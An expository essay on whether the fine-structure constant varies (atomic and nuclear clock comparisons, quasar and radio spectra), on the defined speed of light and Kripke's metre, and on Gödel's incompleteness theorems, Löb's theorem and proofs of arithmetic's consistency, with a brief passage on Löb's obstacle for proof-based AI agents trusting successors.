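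On this definition, the list of constants changes as physics does. Uzan counts 22 for general relativity and the standard model of particle physics together. Three of them (the speed of light, Planck's constant and Newton's constant of gravity) can serve as units, which leaves 19 pure numbers. Neutrinos with mass add at least seven more. Alpha isn't on the list, because physicists can calculate it from two numbers that are on it. A deeper theory might explain some of the 22, or replace one of them with a field, as Paul Dirac suggested in 1937 when he proposed that gravity weakens as the universe ages. A change in alpha would contradict *local position invariance*, the assumption in general relativity that where and when someone performs a non-gravitational experiment doesn't affect the result.

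### Two frequencies from one kind of ion

The most precise test uses ytterbium ions, ytterbium atoms missing one electron. An ion absorbs light only at certain frequencies, each of which lifts an electron from one energy level to another, a change called a transition. In *Improved limits for violations of local position invariance from atomic clock comparisons*, Lange, Huntemann and colleagues (2021) used two of these transitions at PTB, Germany's national metrology institute. They held single ions in electric traps, cooled them with lasers, and kept one laser tuned to each transition.

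The two frequencies respond differently to alpha. In one transition, the electron starts in a shell close to the heavy ytterbium nucleus, where electrons move fast enough for relativity to change their energies considerably, by an amount that depends on alpha. In the other transition, the electron starts further out and the effect is smaller. According to calculations from atomic theory, if alpha rose by a small fraction x, the ratio of the two frequencies would fall by the fraction 6.95x.

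Lange and colleagues measured the ratio 11 times between May 2016 and August 2020. The best straight line through the results had a slope of (−6.8 ± 7.5) × 10⁻¹⁸ per year. Dividing by −6.95 gives a drift in alpha of (1.0 ± 1.1) × 10⁻¹⁸ per year, which is consistent with no drift.

*Optical Ion Clock with Engineered Immunity to Motion-Induced Frequency Shifts* (Lide, Hardin and Sanner, September 2026) added a measurement from a new clock at Colorado State University, which probes both transitions in turn on a single ion. Combined with about ten years of data from PTB, this measurement gives a drift of (2.4 ± 2.7) × 10⁻¹⁹ per year. Lide and colleagues also quote a tighter result from PTB alone, (1.8 ± 2.5) × 10⁻¹⁹ per year.

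Adding data made the limit looser because the new data came from a second apparatus, which has errors of its own that the comparison has to allow for. Someone who uses one apparatus throughout doesn't need to know how far its readings are from the true ratio, as long as the error stays the same. For the less stable of the two transitions, Lange and colleagues put the total uncertainty at 33 parts in 10¹⁸, but the part that might differ from one measurement to the next at only 16. However, a fault that grew slowly in a single apparatus could imitate a drift or hide one, so Lide and colleagues consider independent clocks crucial. Their own clock is only partly independent, since PTB designed and built its ion trap.

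The analysis also assumes that the ion's response to electric fields never changes, although this response would depend slightly on alpha. The circularity is harmless here because the response matters mainly through a correction of about five parts in 10¹⁶, so a small change in it would be negligible next to alpha's direct effect on the ratio.

### A clock made from a nucleus

A thorium-229 nucleus could be thousands of times more sensitive to changes in alpha. Derevianko, Elwell and Hudson (2026), in *Colloquium*, a review of nuclear clocks, attribute this to a coincidence. Between the nucleus's two lowest states, the electromagnetic energy and the strong-force energy change by large amounts that almost cancel, leaving a difference of about 8.4 electronvolts, small enough for a laser to supply. Suppose the electromagnetic energy differs by 50,000 electronvolts between the two states. If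 alpha rose by one part in a million, that difference would change by 0.05 electronvolts, or 0.6 per cent of 8.4. This is about 6,000 times the proportional change in alpha.

The exact factor is uncertain because it depends on how the shape and size of the nucleus differ between the two states. Derevianko and colleagues cite one estimate of 5,900 ± 2,300 and another of about 8,200 with the opposite sign. They expect a large factor but mention finely tuned "nightmare" scenarios in which it would be smaller.

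According to *How constant is the fine structure constant?*, a news release from TU Wien, the Vienna university that makes the thorium crystals, the method can detect changes in alpha some six thousand times more precisely than earlier ones. That figure describes how strongly the nucleus responds to a change in alpha, and no clock has yet achieved that precision. The first stand-alone nuclear clock, in which the thorium itself steers the laser, dates from June 2026. In *A thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop*, Toscani De Col, Riebner and colleagues (2026) compared it with a ytterbium clock for about 23 hours and found no oscillation with a period between 20 seconds and a day. However, the thorium clock's frequency was reproducible from day to day only to about five parts in 10¹³, probably because the laser passed through slightly different parts of a strained crystal. Dividing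 this by the nucleus's sensitivity factor of 5,900 shows that two runs a year apart would test alpha to about one part in 10¹⁶, a few hundred times less precisely than ytterbium does. *The 229Th Isomer* (2026) therefore still uses ytterbium for its limit on the drift of alpha, but points out that a thorium clock could catch up before it is as stable as the best atomic clocks.

### Quasars and a claim of change

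Astronomers can look for changes in alpha over far longer periods. A *quasar* is the extremely bright centre of a distant galaxy, and gas in nearer galaxies absorbs some frequencies of its light on the way to Earth. The expansion of the universe lowers all these frequencies by the same factor, so it does not change their ratios, but a different alpha would.

In 1999 John Webb and colleagues used such spectra to report that alpha had been a few parts per million smaller in the past. Uzan credits this claim with reviving interest in the subject. The early spectra came from the Keck telescope in Hawaii. In 2011 Webb's group added data from the Very Large Telescope in Chile and reported a pattern across the sky, with alpha larger in one direction and smaller in the opposite direction. The effect was 8 ± 2 parts per million, four sigma from zero.

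The two telescopes mostly observe different halves of the sky, so a difference between instruments can look like a difference between directions. Astronomers later found distortions in the spectrographs' wavelength scales. A quasar's image can also move within the slit, which shifts the spectral lines. Observations designed to avoid such errors found no clear change in the constant. For example, Michael Murphy and colleagues used a newer spectrograph in Chile to measure a change of 1.3 ± 1.3 parts per million for one quasar, with a further systematic uncertainty of 0.4. Murphy had led some of the early analyses that favoured a change.

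The tightest limit now comes from radio astronomy. Muller, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A sub-ppm upper limit on the cosmological variations*, which a journal published in February 2026, used the ALMA telescope array to observe gas in front of the quasar PKS 1830−211. The gas absorbed the light roughly half the age of the universe ago. It contains water and methylidyne (CH), a molecule of one carbon and one hydrogen atom, whose lines respond differently to alpha and to μ, the mass of the proton divided by that of the electron. A change in either would make the two molecules appear to move at different speeds, by an amount δv:

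δv/c = 1.6 × Δα/α + 0.8 × Δμ/μ

Here Δα/α is the fractional change in alpha. Muller and colleagues found δv = −0.048 ± 0.028 kilometres per second. Their three-sigma limit is the size of this value plus three times its uncertainty, which is 0.132 kilometres per second, or 0.44 millionths of the speed of light. If μ stayed the same, alpha changed by less than 0.44/1.6, or 0.28 parts per million. But if μ fell by twice the fraction by which alpha rose, the two effects on the lines would cancel. Earlier observations of methanol limit any change in μ to 0.54 parts per million. If μ changed by that much, the limit on alpha would be (0.44 + 0.8 × 0.54)/1.6, or 0.55 parts per million.

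This result averages 18 observations, which scatter about twice as widely as their stated uncertainties imply. Doubling the uncertainty of the average to match would raise the limit to about 0.7 parts per million, still well below the 2.7 from the best earlier measurement of a single gas cloud. Muller and colleagues also observed a second quasar, close to the opposite end of Webb's pattern. The pattern predicts a difference of about 13 parts per million between the two places, but they found less than 1.6. Two quasars at different distances are a small sample, but together with the known instrumental errors they leave little reason to believe in the pattern.

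Other astronomers have looked where gravity is stronger. Hees, Do and colleagues (2020), in *Search for a Variation of the Fine Structure*, compared absorption lines from five giant stars near the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way and measured a difference of (1.0 ± 5.8) × 10⁻⁶ between alpha there and on Earth. Nearly all of the precision came from the star in the weakest gravity, whose uncertainty was about twenty times smaller than that of any of the others. If alpha varied in proportion to gravitational potential, clocks on Earth would test this about a hundred million times better, using the yearly change in the Earth's distance from the Sun. The stars are useful for testing theories in which the effect is hidden in the solar system or grows near a black hole. *Probing Fundamental Constant Oscillation in the Galactic Center with S-Star Spectroscopy* (2025) proposes to search the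 same region for oscillations of alpha.

### What a null result leaves open

At two sigma, the combined ytterbium data limit any rise in alpha to at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ per year. Over seven billion years, a drift at that rate would add up to about 0.005 parts per million, a hundredth of the quasar limit. The quasar measurements are still needed because this calculation assumes that alpha has always drifted at the rate of the past decade, and the clock data cover little more than a billionth of that time.

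The same assumption affects calculations in the other direction. *Varying Alpha* (2008) converts the early quasar claims into a present drift of 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ per year if the change was steady. If alpha is instead controlled by a field that slows down as dark energy comes to dominate the expansion of the universe, the same claims imply a drift of only 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ per year. Today's clock measurements exclude both figures by a wide margin, but they don't exclude a field that slowed down sooner. *Time evolution of the fine structure constant*, written when Webb's claims were new, points out that a simple non-linear history could reconcile a past change with tight limits from measurements on Earth. *Precision Spectroscopy of Atomic Hydrogen and Variations of Fundamental Constants* adds that alpha might have levelled off or be at the turning point of an oscillation.

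Melchiorri (2026), in *Atomic clocks, free-fall tests, and the relativistic galaxy dipole*, explains why clocks alone can't rule out that alpha depends on a field. If it does, the drift in alpha is the product of how strongly alpha depends on the field and how fast the field is changing, and both are unknown. A null result can mean that either is small, or both. If the field is almost stationary, alpha could depend on it strongly without clocks detecting a drift. Melchiorri also notes that the result applies to the universe at large only if the field in the laboratory follows the cosmic one, and in some theories nearby matter holds the laboratory field in place.

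So the clock and quasar measurements together show only that alpha has been constant, within the stated limits, at the times and places that people have checked. Expecting it to be the same next year relies on induction. The possibilities in the last two paragraphs are only those that physicists have thought of.

### The value depends on the method and the energy

Looking for a change in alpha doesn't require an exact value, which is fortunate because the best values disagree. One method measures how fast an atom recoils when it absorbs light. This gives the ratio of Planck's constant to the atom's mass, from which physicists calculate alpha with the help of other measured constants. Another method measures the electron's magnetism and finds the alpha that would produce it according to quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of electric charges and light. Uzan gives these results:

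| Method | 1/α |
|---|---|
| recoil of rubidium atoms | 137.035999206 ± 0.000000011 |
| recoil of caesium atoms | 137.035999046 ± 0.000000027 |
| magnetism of the electron | 137.035999166 ± 0.000000015 |

The rubidium and caesium values differ by only about one part in a billion, but that is 5.5 sigma, a gap that chance would almost never produce if both uncertainties were right. Alpha can't have changed by that much between the two experiments, published in 2018 and 2020, because the ytterbium clocks were running in those years and would have revealed a change a hundred million times smaller. Most likely, at least one of the groups made an error it has not found. The value from the electron's magnetism lies between the other two and agrees perfectly with neither, so it doesn't settle which group is wrong.

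Alpha also depends on the energy at which physicists measure it. In quantum theory, a charge disturbs the empty space around it, which partly hides the charge from a distance. Particles that collide at higher energy get closer to each other and are affected by more of it. The familiar 1/137 is the value at very low energy. At the energy that corresponds to the mass of the Z boson, a heavy particle that carries the weak nuclear force, alpha is about 1/128, some 7 per cent larger. Experiments at the same energy should still give the same result every time, so this isn't a drift over time. But "the value of alpha" is definite only once a theory has supplied a scale and a convention for calculating it.

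### A speed that nobody can measure any more

The speed of light used to have an uncertainty as well. In 1972 Kenneth Evenson and colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards in Boulder, Colorado, measured both the frequency and the wavelength of an infrared laser. The frequency was 88.376181627 trillion cycles per second and the wavelength was 3.392231376 millionths of a metre. Multiplying them gave a speed of 299,792,456.2 metres per second, with an uncertainty of 1.1 metres per second, about a hundred times smaller than before.

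Nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the wavelength. At the time, the metre was defined as a fixed number of wavelengths of orange light from krypton atoms. That light has a small, slightly lopsided spread of wavelengths, so laboratories could not agree exactly on its centre. A better laser would not have helped, because the definition of the metre was not precise enough.

In 1983 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the international body responsible for units, therefore redefined the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The number was within the uncertainty of the measurements, so the new metre matched the old one. The speed of light in metres per second has been exact ever since, and no experiment can correct it. A laboratory that repeated Evenson's experiment today and compared the wavelength with a metal bar would be measuring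 the bar's length, and any uncertainty would be in that length rather than in the speed of light.

A revision adopted in 2018 fixed Planck's constant and the proton's charge in the same way. In the formula for alpha, e, ħ and c now all have exact values, so any uncertainty in alpha carries over to ε₀. The conference could fix c because this only meant choosing a unit of length, but it could not fix alpha, which has the same value in any units.

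The definition does rely on some claims about light that experiments could refute, such as the claim that light has a single speed. If light went faster from north to south than from east to west, the definition would yield two different metres. In 2015 Moritz Nagel and colleagues published a test with microwaves in two cooled sapphire crystals, mounted at right angles on a turntable. A difference in speed between directions would have changed the crystals' resonant frequencies as they turned, but the team found no such change at a level of about one part in 10¹⁸.

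Light's speed might also depend on its energy. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays that had travelled for about seven billion years. One very energetic photon (a particle of light) arrived within about a second of much less energetic ones. If they set out together, their speeds agreed to within a few parts in 10¹⁸. The Chinese observatory LHAASO has since used a burst from 2022 to set stricter limits.

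In relativity, c is also the greatest possible speed. Light reaches it only if photons have no mass. Uzan lists an upper limit of 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts for the photon's mass, so visible light could be slower than c by at most about one part in 10³⁷. Gravitational waves should also travel at c. In 2017, gravitational waves and gamma rays from the merger of two neutron stars reached the Earth within two seconds of each other after some 130 million years, which limits any difference in their speeds to a few parts in 10¹⁵.

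### Knowing a length by stipulation

For most of its history the metre was the length of a metal bar kept near Paris. Saul Kripke used such a bar in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, to argue that people can know some contingent truths *a priori*, without evidence from experience. If someone defines "one metre" as the length of a certain stick at a certain moment, that person knows without measuring that the stick is one metre long at that moment. But the stick could have been hotter then, and so longer. Kripke argued that "one metre" names a particular length and keeps that meaning when we talk about what might have happened, so the stick might not have been one metre long.

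The philosopher Keith Donnellan objected in 1977 that the person who introduces the unit knows only that the sentence "The stick is one metre long" is true, which is knowledge about words. Someone could introduce the unit without seeing the stick, and would then have no idea how long it was. Defenders of Kripke can reply that someone looking at the stick does know which length they are naming, but then part of that knowledge seems to come from looking. Either way, nobody learns from the stipulation how the stick compares with other objects, which a measurement would show.

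"Light travels 299,792,458 metres in a second" now has the same status. Anyone who knows the definition of the metre can know that the sentence is true without measuring anything, provided that light has a single speed. If "metre" names a length, as Kripke's account suggests, then light might have travelled more or fewer metres in a second than it does. Some physicists would dispute this, because they regard c as a conversion factor between units of space and time, like the number of feet in a mile. They would say that only pure numbers such as alpha could have been different in any real sense.

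### Could alpha have been different?

Nobody stipulated the value of alpha, so the question is harder. *Humeans*, named after David Hume, deny that anything in nature forces one event to follow another. In David Lewis's version, the laws are the statements in the summary of everything that ever happens that best balances simplicity and information. Alpha belongs in this summary because a single number helps to describe many facts about spectra and chemistry. If those facts had been different, the best summary might have contained another number, so on this view both the laws and the constants are contingent.

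This view fits the practice of physicists, who calculate what stars or atoms would be like if alpha had another value and don't run into contradictions. Critics usually object that it gets explanation backwards. People say that two electrons repel each other because of a law, but if the law is only a summary, it holds because electrons repel each other. Barry Loewer replies for the Humeans that the two explanations are of different kinds. The particular facts make it true that something is a law, and the law then explains particular facts by showing how they fit into a pattern. Critics doubt that a pattern can explain its own parts.

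*Dispositional essentialists*, such as Brian Ellis and Alexander Bird, hold that what a property does is part of what it is. For them, electric charge is by its nature a disposition to attract and repel other charges in a definite way. A property that produced weaker forces would not be charge, just as a metal with a different atomic number would not be gold on Kripke's view. The laws about charge then hold wherever there is charge. If the nature of charge includes the exact strength of the force, alpha also has the same value wherever there is charge.

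An essentialist can accept the calculations about other values of alpha and say that they describe worlds with a different property that resembles charge. To a Humean, this looks like a decision about how to use the word "charge". They disagree mainly about whether the strength of the force is part of what charge is or only something true of it. Essentialists have more trouble with the speed of light, because a limit that applies to everything doesn't seem to belong to the nature of any particular property. Ellis attributes such general laws to the nature of the world as a whole, which critics find much less plausible than the claim about charge.

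Comparing clocks can't show which of the two views is right, since both predict the same frequencies. Even a confirmed drift in alpha would not refute the essentialists, who could say that the nature of charge includes its dependence on some field. But if they are right about the constants, alpha could not have had any other value in a world with electric charge, yet people can learn its value only by measuring it. The physicists who obtained different values from rubidium and caesium would then be disagreeing about a necessary truth.

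## Arithmetic and the proof of its own consistency

Physicists can learn the value of alpha only by measuring it, and every measurement carries an uncertainty, whereas arithmetic needs no instruments. Arithmetic is also a promising place to look for a non-circular certificate, because a derivation is a finite string of symbols and numbers can encode such strings. A system for reasoning about numbers can therefore prove things about derivations, including its own. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to prove that the more powerful methods of mathematics would never lead to a contradiction, using elementary reasoning about strings of symbols, which nobody doubted. Two theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 convinced most logicians that this plan could not work as Hilbert intended.

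### The axioms of Peano arithmetic

The standard formal system for the whole numbers is *Peano arithmetic*, or PA. Its axioms include the two rules for addition that gave 2 + 2 = 4:

- next(a) is never 0
- if next(a) = next(b), then a = b
- a + 0 = a
- a + next(b) = next(a + b)
- a × 0 = 0
- a × next(b) = (a × b) + a
- induction: if 0 has a property, and next(a) has it whenever a has it, then every number has it

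A "property" here is anything a formula of the language can express. Induction is therefore a *scheme*, a pattern that yields infinitely many axioms, one for each formula. A machine can still check whether a given sentence fits the pattern.

If we drop induction from PA and add an axiom that every number except 0 comes directly after some number, we get *Robinson arithmetic*, or Q, which is very weak. Q proves each of 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on, but it does not prove that 0 + a = a for every a. So a system can prove every instance of a general statement without proving the statement itself. PA proves this one by induction. The zero rule gives 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + a = a, then 0 + next(a) = next(0 + a) = next(a).

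### Proofs as numbers

Gödel gave each symbol a number. Suppose "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2. The formula "0 = 0" then gets the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, where the exponents of successive primes are the numbers of the symbols in order. Anyone can recover the formula by factoring 90. A derivation is a list of formulas, so the same method turns it into one enormous number, and checking the derivation becomes a calculation.

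PA is strong enough for all such calculations. Its language contains a formula Proof(x, y), which is true exactly when x codes a derivation in PA of the formula with code y. For any two particular numbers, PA proves this formula if it is true and refutes it if it is false. □A stands for the sentence "there is a number that codes a derivation of A". If A has a derivation, PA proves □A by checking that derivation's code. If A has no derivation, PA can prove of each number in turn that it does not code one, but it may be unable to prove that no number does.

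The *diagonal lemma* makes a kind of self-reference possible. For any formula F(x) with x as its only free variable, there is a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if F(the code of D)". To construct D, let s(n) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code n and replacing its variable with the number n. Let k be the code of the formula F(s(x)), and let D be the sentence F(s(k)), which we get by replacing x with k. By definition, s(k) is the code of the sentence we get by putting k into the formula with code k. That formula is F(s(x)), so the sentence is D. D therefore applies F to its own code, and PA can prove that s(k) is that code. Applying a formula to its own code resembles a step Georg Cantor had used to show that some infinite collections cannot be fully listed.

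### The first incompleteness theorem

Gödel applied this construction to the formula "x is not the code of a provable sentence". The result is a sentence G for which PA proves:

G if and only if not □G

The diagonalization lemma guarantees only that G and the formula expressing G's unprovability have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* therefore advises caution about the common description of G as a sentence that says of itself that it is unprovable.

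Suppose PA proved G. It would then also prove □G, because the derivation of G can be checked within PA. But G is equivalent to "not □G", so PA would also prove "not □G" and would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.

Suppose instead that PA proved "not G". It would then prove □G, the statement that some number codes a derivation of G, although it could also prove of each particular number that it does not code one. Gödel ruled this out by assuming that PA is *ω-consistent*, meaning that it never proves that some number has a property while also proving of each particular number that the number lacks that property. This assumption is stronger than consistency, but in 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency is enough if G is replaced by a different sentence, R, which is equivalent to the claim that for every derivation of R there is a derivation of "not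 R" with a smaller code.

The general theorem applies to any consistent system that contains or can interpret Q and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can recognise. Such a system can neither prove nor refute some sentence of its language, so it is not negation-complete. Adding G as an axiom does not make PA complete, because the enlarged system has an undecidable sentence of its own.

If PA is consistent, then PA cannot prove G. G is then true, because PA proves that G is equivalent to its own unprovability. But this argument assumes that PA is consistent.

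### Löb's theorem and the second incompleteness theorem

For the second theorem, □ has to satisfy three *derivability conditions*, which Martin Löb formulated in 1955. The arrow means "if … then".

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA proves □A → □□A.

Condition 2 is that PA proves that whenever A and "if A, then B" are theorems of PA, B is too. Condition 3 is that PA proves condition 1.

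By *Löb's theorem*, if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* derives the theorem from the three conditions and the diagonal lemma. Suppose PA proves □A → A. The lemma gives a sentence B for which PA proves "B if and only if (□B → A)". Then PA proves each of the following lines.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B → (□B → A) | choice of B |
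| 2 | □(B → (□B → A)) | line 1 and condition 1 |
| 3 | □B → □(□B → A) | line 2 and condition 2 |
| 4 | □B → (□□B → □A) | line 3 and condition 2 |
| 5 | □B → □□B | condition 3 |
| 6 | □B → □A | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □B → A | line 6 and the supposition |
| 8 | B | line 7 and choice of B |
| 9 | □B | line 8 and condition 1 |
| 10 | A | lines 7 and 9 |

The theorem is surprising because PA proves □A → A only for sentences A that it proves anyway. The formula means that if A is provable, then A holds, and anyone who thinks PA is sound will accept it for every A. Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that are equivalent to their own provability. If PA proves "H if and only if □H", then it proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

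Now let A be the false sentence 0 = 1. Logicians express PA's consistency as "not □(0 = 1)", abbreviated Con(PA). If PA proved Con(PA), it would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, since a conditional with a false first part is true. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

This theorem also holds for other systems, but it has more requirements than the first theorem. The system must be consistent and have mechanically recognisable axioms, and the formula that expresses provability must satisfy the derivability conditions. The standard proofs also need somewhat more arithmetic than Q, such as Q with induction for simple formulas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Robert Jeroslow found a way to avoid condition 2 in 1973, although Löb's theorem still needs it.

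Löb's theorem poses a problem for artificial agents that rely on proofs. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that acts only on a proof that the action is safe, and that wants to build a successor that uses the same rule and proof system. To approve the successor in general, the agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. This requires □A → A for every A of the form "this action is safe", and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It could build a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation would be weaker than the last. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, try to avoid the problem with agents that weigh probabilities instead of demanding proofs, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. They sketch conditions under which such an agent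 has no reason to modify itself. However, they call one of the assumptions they try "bold and unjustifiable", because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

### What a self-proof would be worth

Even if Peano arithmetic (PA) had proved its own consistency, the proof would not have reassured anyone who doubted PA, because an inconsistent system also proves its own consistency. Software that certifies its own correctness has the same problem, since faulty software could do so too.

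A consistent system can also prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot disprove the sentence "PA is inconsistent", so adding that sentence as an axiom produces another consistent system. Because the new system contains PA, it proves its own inconsistency. That theorem is false, so the system is consistent but not sound.

The second theorem matters because Hilbert wanted to prove the consistency of strong systems by weak methods. Any method that PA can formalise is no stronger than PA, so if PA cannot prove Con(PA), no part of PA can either. Nor can any part of PA prove the consistency of a stronger system such as set theory, since the consistency of PA would follow.

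There is a short proof that PA is consistent. PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers, its rules lead only from truths to truths, and 0 = 1 is false, so no derivation ends in 0 = 1. Most mathematicians accept this argument, but it uses the notion of a true sentence of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that the language of arithmetic cannot define that notion.

*Tarski's theorem* says that if a system containing enough arithmetic is consistent, its language has no formula True(x) for which the system proves "True(the code of A) if and only if A" for every sentence A. If there were one, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L that the system proves equivalent to "not True(the code of L)". But the system would also prove L equivalent to "True(the code of L)", so it would be inconsistent. A similar argument shows that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes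 of the true sentences. Some formula is true of exactly the codes of the sentences provable in PA, so truth and provability in PA are different. Gödel first found incompleteness this way in 1930.

Arithmetic can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. For any fixed limit on how many times "every" and "some" alternate, a formula of arithmetic defines truth for the sentences below that limit. With these formulas PA can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. Again, it proves each instance but not the generalisation that every such set is consistent.

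### Gentzen's proof and the ladder of systems

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA without a definition of truth. He used *ordinals*, which continue counting past all the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. *Epsilon-zero*, or ε₀, is the first ordinal larger than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The ordinals below ε₀ have finite notations, so we can code them as numbers and compare them by calculation.

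A descending sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps. To see how this can settle a question about ordinary numbers, take 4 and write it as 2². Replace every 2 with 3, which gives 27, and subtract 1. The result, 26, is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 in powers of 3. Replace the base 3 with 4 and subtract 1 again, which gives 41, and go on to 60, 83 and 109. The numbers keep growing for so long that the count of steps has more than a hundred million digits. Yet Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every sequence of this kind eventually reaches 0. If we write ω for the base each time, the sequence becomes

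ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2, …

These ordinals get smaller at every step, so the sequence has to end. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem.

Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each derivation in PA and described a procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If one such derivation existed, repeating the procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible, so PA is consistent.

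The proof assumes elementary arithmetic together with induction up to ε₀. PA cannot prove that induction principle, by the second incompleteness theorem, but Gentzen also showed that PA proves induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀ (Gadsby 2025, *Properties of Selector Proofs*).

Gentzen needed induction up to ε₀ only for simple properties that a calculation can check, while PA allows induction for formulas of any complexity. His proof therefore offers some reassurance to someone who distrusts induction on complicated formulas but finds induction up to ε₀ clear, and none to someone who doubts both.

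Stronger systems prove the consistency of PA more easily. Let PA₁ be PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom, PA₂ be PA₁ with Con(PA₁) added, and so on. Each new system proves that the previous one is consistent, but none proves its own consistency. The union of all these systems proves that each of them is consistent, but not that the union itself is. Set theory is far stronger and also proves that PA is consistent. Set theory with an added axiom that certain very large infinite sets exist proves that ordinary set theory is consistent.

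Each higher system contains the lower ones, so if Peano arithmetic (PA) were inconsistent, all the others would be too, and their proofs of PA's consistency would be worthless. Each step up therefore relies on more assumptions. The regress of grounds for certainty has the same structure, but in arithmetic a theorem establishes it.

### Systems that seem to escape

Gödel's theorems do not apply to some systems because those systems can express too little. *Presburger arithmetic* has addition but no multiplication. Its language can express that every number is even or odd, but not that a number is prime. Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that it is negation-complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its language, and a machine can decide every such sentence. Tarski showed the same for elementary Euclidean geometry and for the elementary theory of the real numbers, which has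 both addition and multiplication. The theory of the real numbers can include multiplication and remain complete because no formula in its language defines the whole numbers, which Gödel's coding requires. Euclid's theorem about the angles of a triangle therefore belongs to a complete elementary geometry. But these theories cannot describe derivations, so they cannot certify their own reliability.

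Dan Willard designed weak systems that do prove their own consistency and surveyed them in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011). One group of these systems proves that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two have a product. Doubling 2 ten times, which takes only addition, gives 2,048, whereas squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. Operations on codes of derivations produce large numbers by repeated multiplication, and a system that cannot prove that these numbers exist cannot prove the derivability conditions.

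Willard's systems include their own consistency as an axiom, which he wrote using the diagonal lemma. It states that no contradiction follows from the system's axioms, including itself. Adding such an axiom to PA would make PA inconsistent, by the second theorem, so Willard had to prove from outside, with stronger methods, that his systems remain consistent with it. In this group of systems, the axiom also covers only proofs that do not use intermediate lemmas, which is why the titles of several of his papers refer to the "partial respects" in which a system can verify itself.

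*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) gives an example that looks less contrived. Pakhomov's theory proves that each particular finite set built up from the empty set exists, but every finite part of the theory has a model with only finitely many objects. The theory proves a natural statement of its own consistency for ordinary proofs. Pavel Pudlák had shown that no consistent theory that interprets Q can do this, but Pakhomov's theory is too weak to interpret Q.

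Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 that PA can prove its own consistency if we describe its axioms in an unusual way. Suppose we count an axiom of PA as an "axiom" only if it and all the axioms listed before it are jointly consistent. If PA is consistent, all its axioms count. PA can easily prove that no contradiction follows from the "axioms", because the definition ends the list before any axiom that would make it inconsistent. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a cruder example, in which a sentence is "provable" if PA proves it and it is not 0 = 1. PA immediately proves that 0 = 1 is not "provable" in this sense.

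These tricks change only the description of PA's theorems, not the theorems themselves. Feferman excluded them by requiring a description that lets a mechanical search list the axioms, a requirement his own definition does not meet. So the second theorem applies to consistency only under a suitable description, and someone has to judge which ones are suitable, whereas the first theorem has no such condition.

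### Artemov's claim about Peano arithmetic

The logician Sergei Artemov accepts Gödel's mathematics but argues that PA does prove its own consistency. If PA is consistent, it has a model in which Con(PA) is false. This model contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, and also *non-standard* elements larger than all of them. One of these satisfies the formula for "codes a derivation of 0 = 1", although no actual derivation corresponds to it. Artemov concludes in *Provability of Consistency* (2026) that Con(PA) is too strong, because consistency is only about finite derivations, whose codes are ordinary numbers. He argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) that a faithful statement of consistency would be the infinite series of sentences "0 does not code a derivation of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a derivation of 0 = 1", and so on.

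If PA is consistent, it proves every sentence in this series by routine calculation. Artemov offers a *selector proof*, which consists of a computable function that turns any number n into a derivation in PA of the sentence about n, and a single derivation in PA showing that the function always works. If n codes a derivation, the function computes the complexity of its formulas and selects a partial definition of truth that covers them. It then proves, line by line, that every formula in the derivation is true in this limited sense. Since 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, it cannot be the last line. No single partial definition covers all derivations, so the method does not produce a proof of Con(PA).

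The philosopher Richard Kimberly (Riki) Heck objected in 2019 that a much weaker system than PA proves something very similar about *every* theory that contains Q, even PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Either the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including the required sentence about n, or it is consistent and proves that sentence by calculation. Artemov replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) that he had proposed a different notion. Heck answered that the proof Artemov did propose is an informal proof of the same weak statement.

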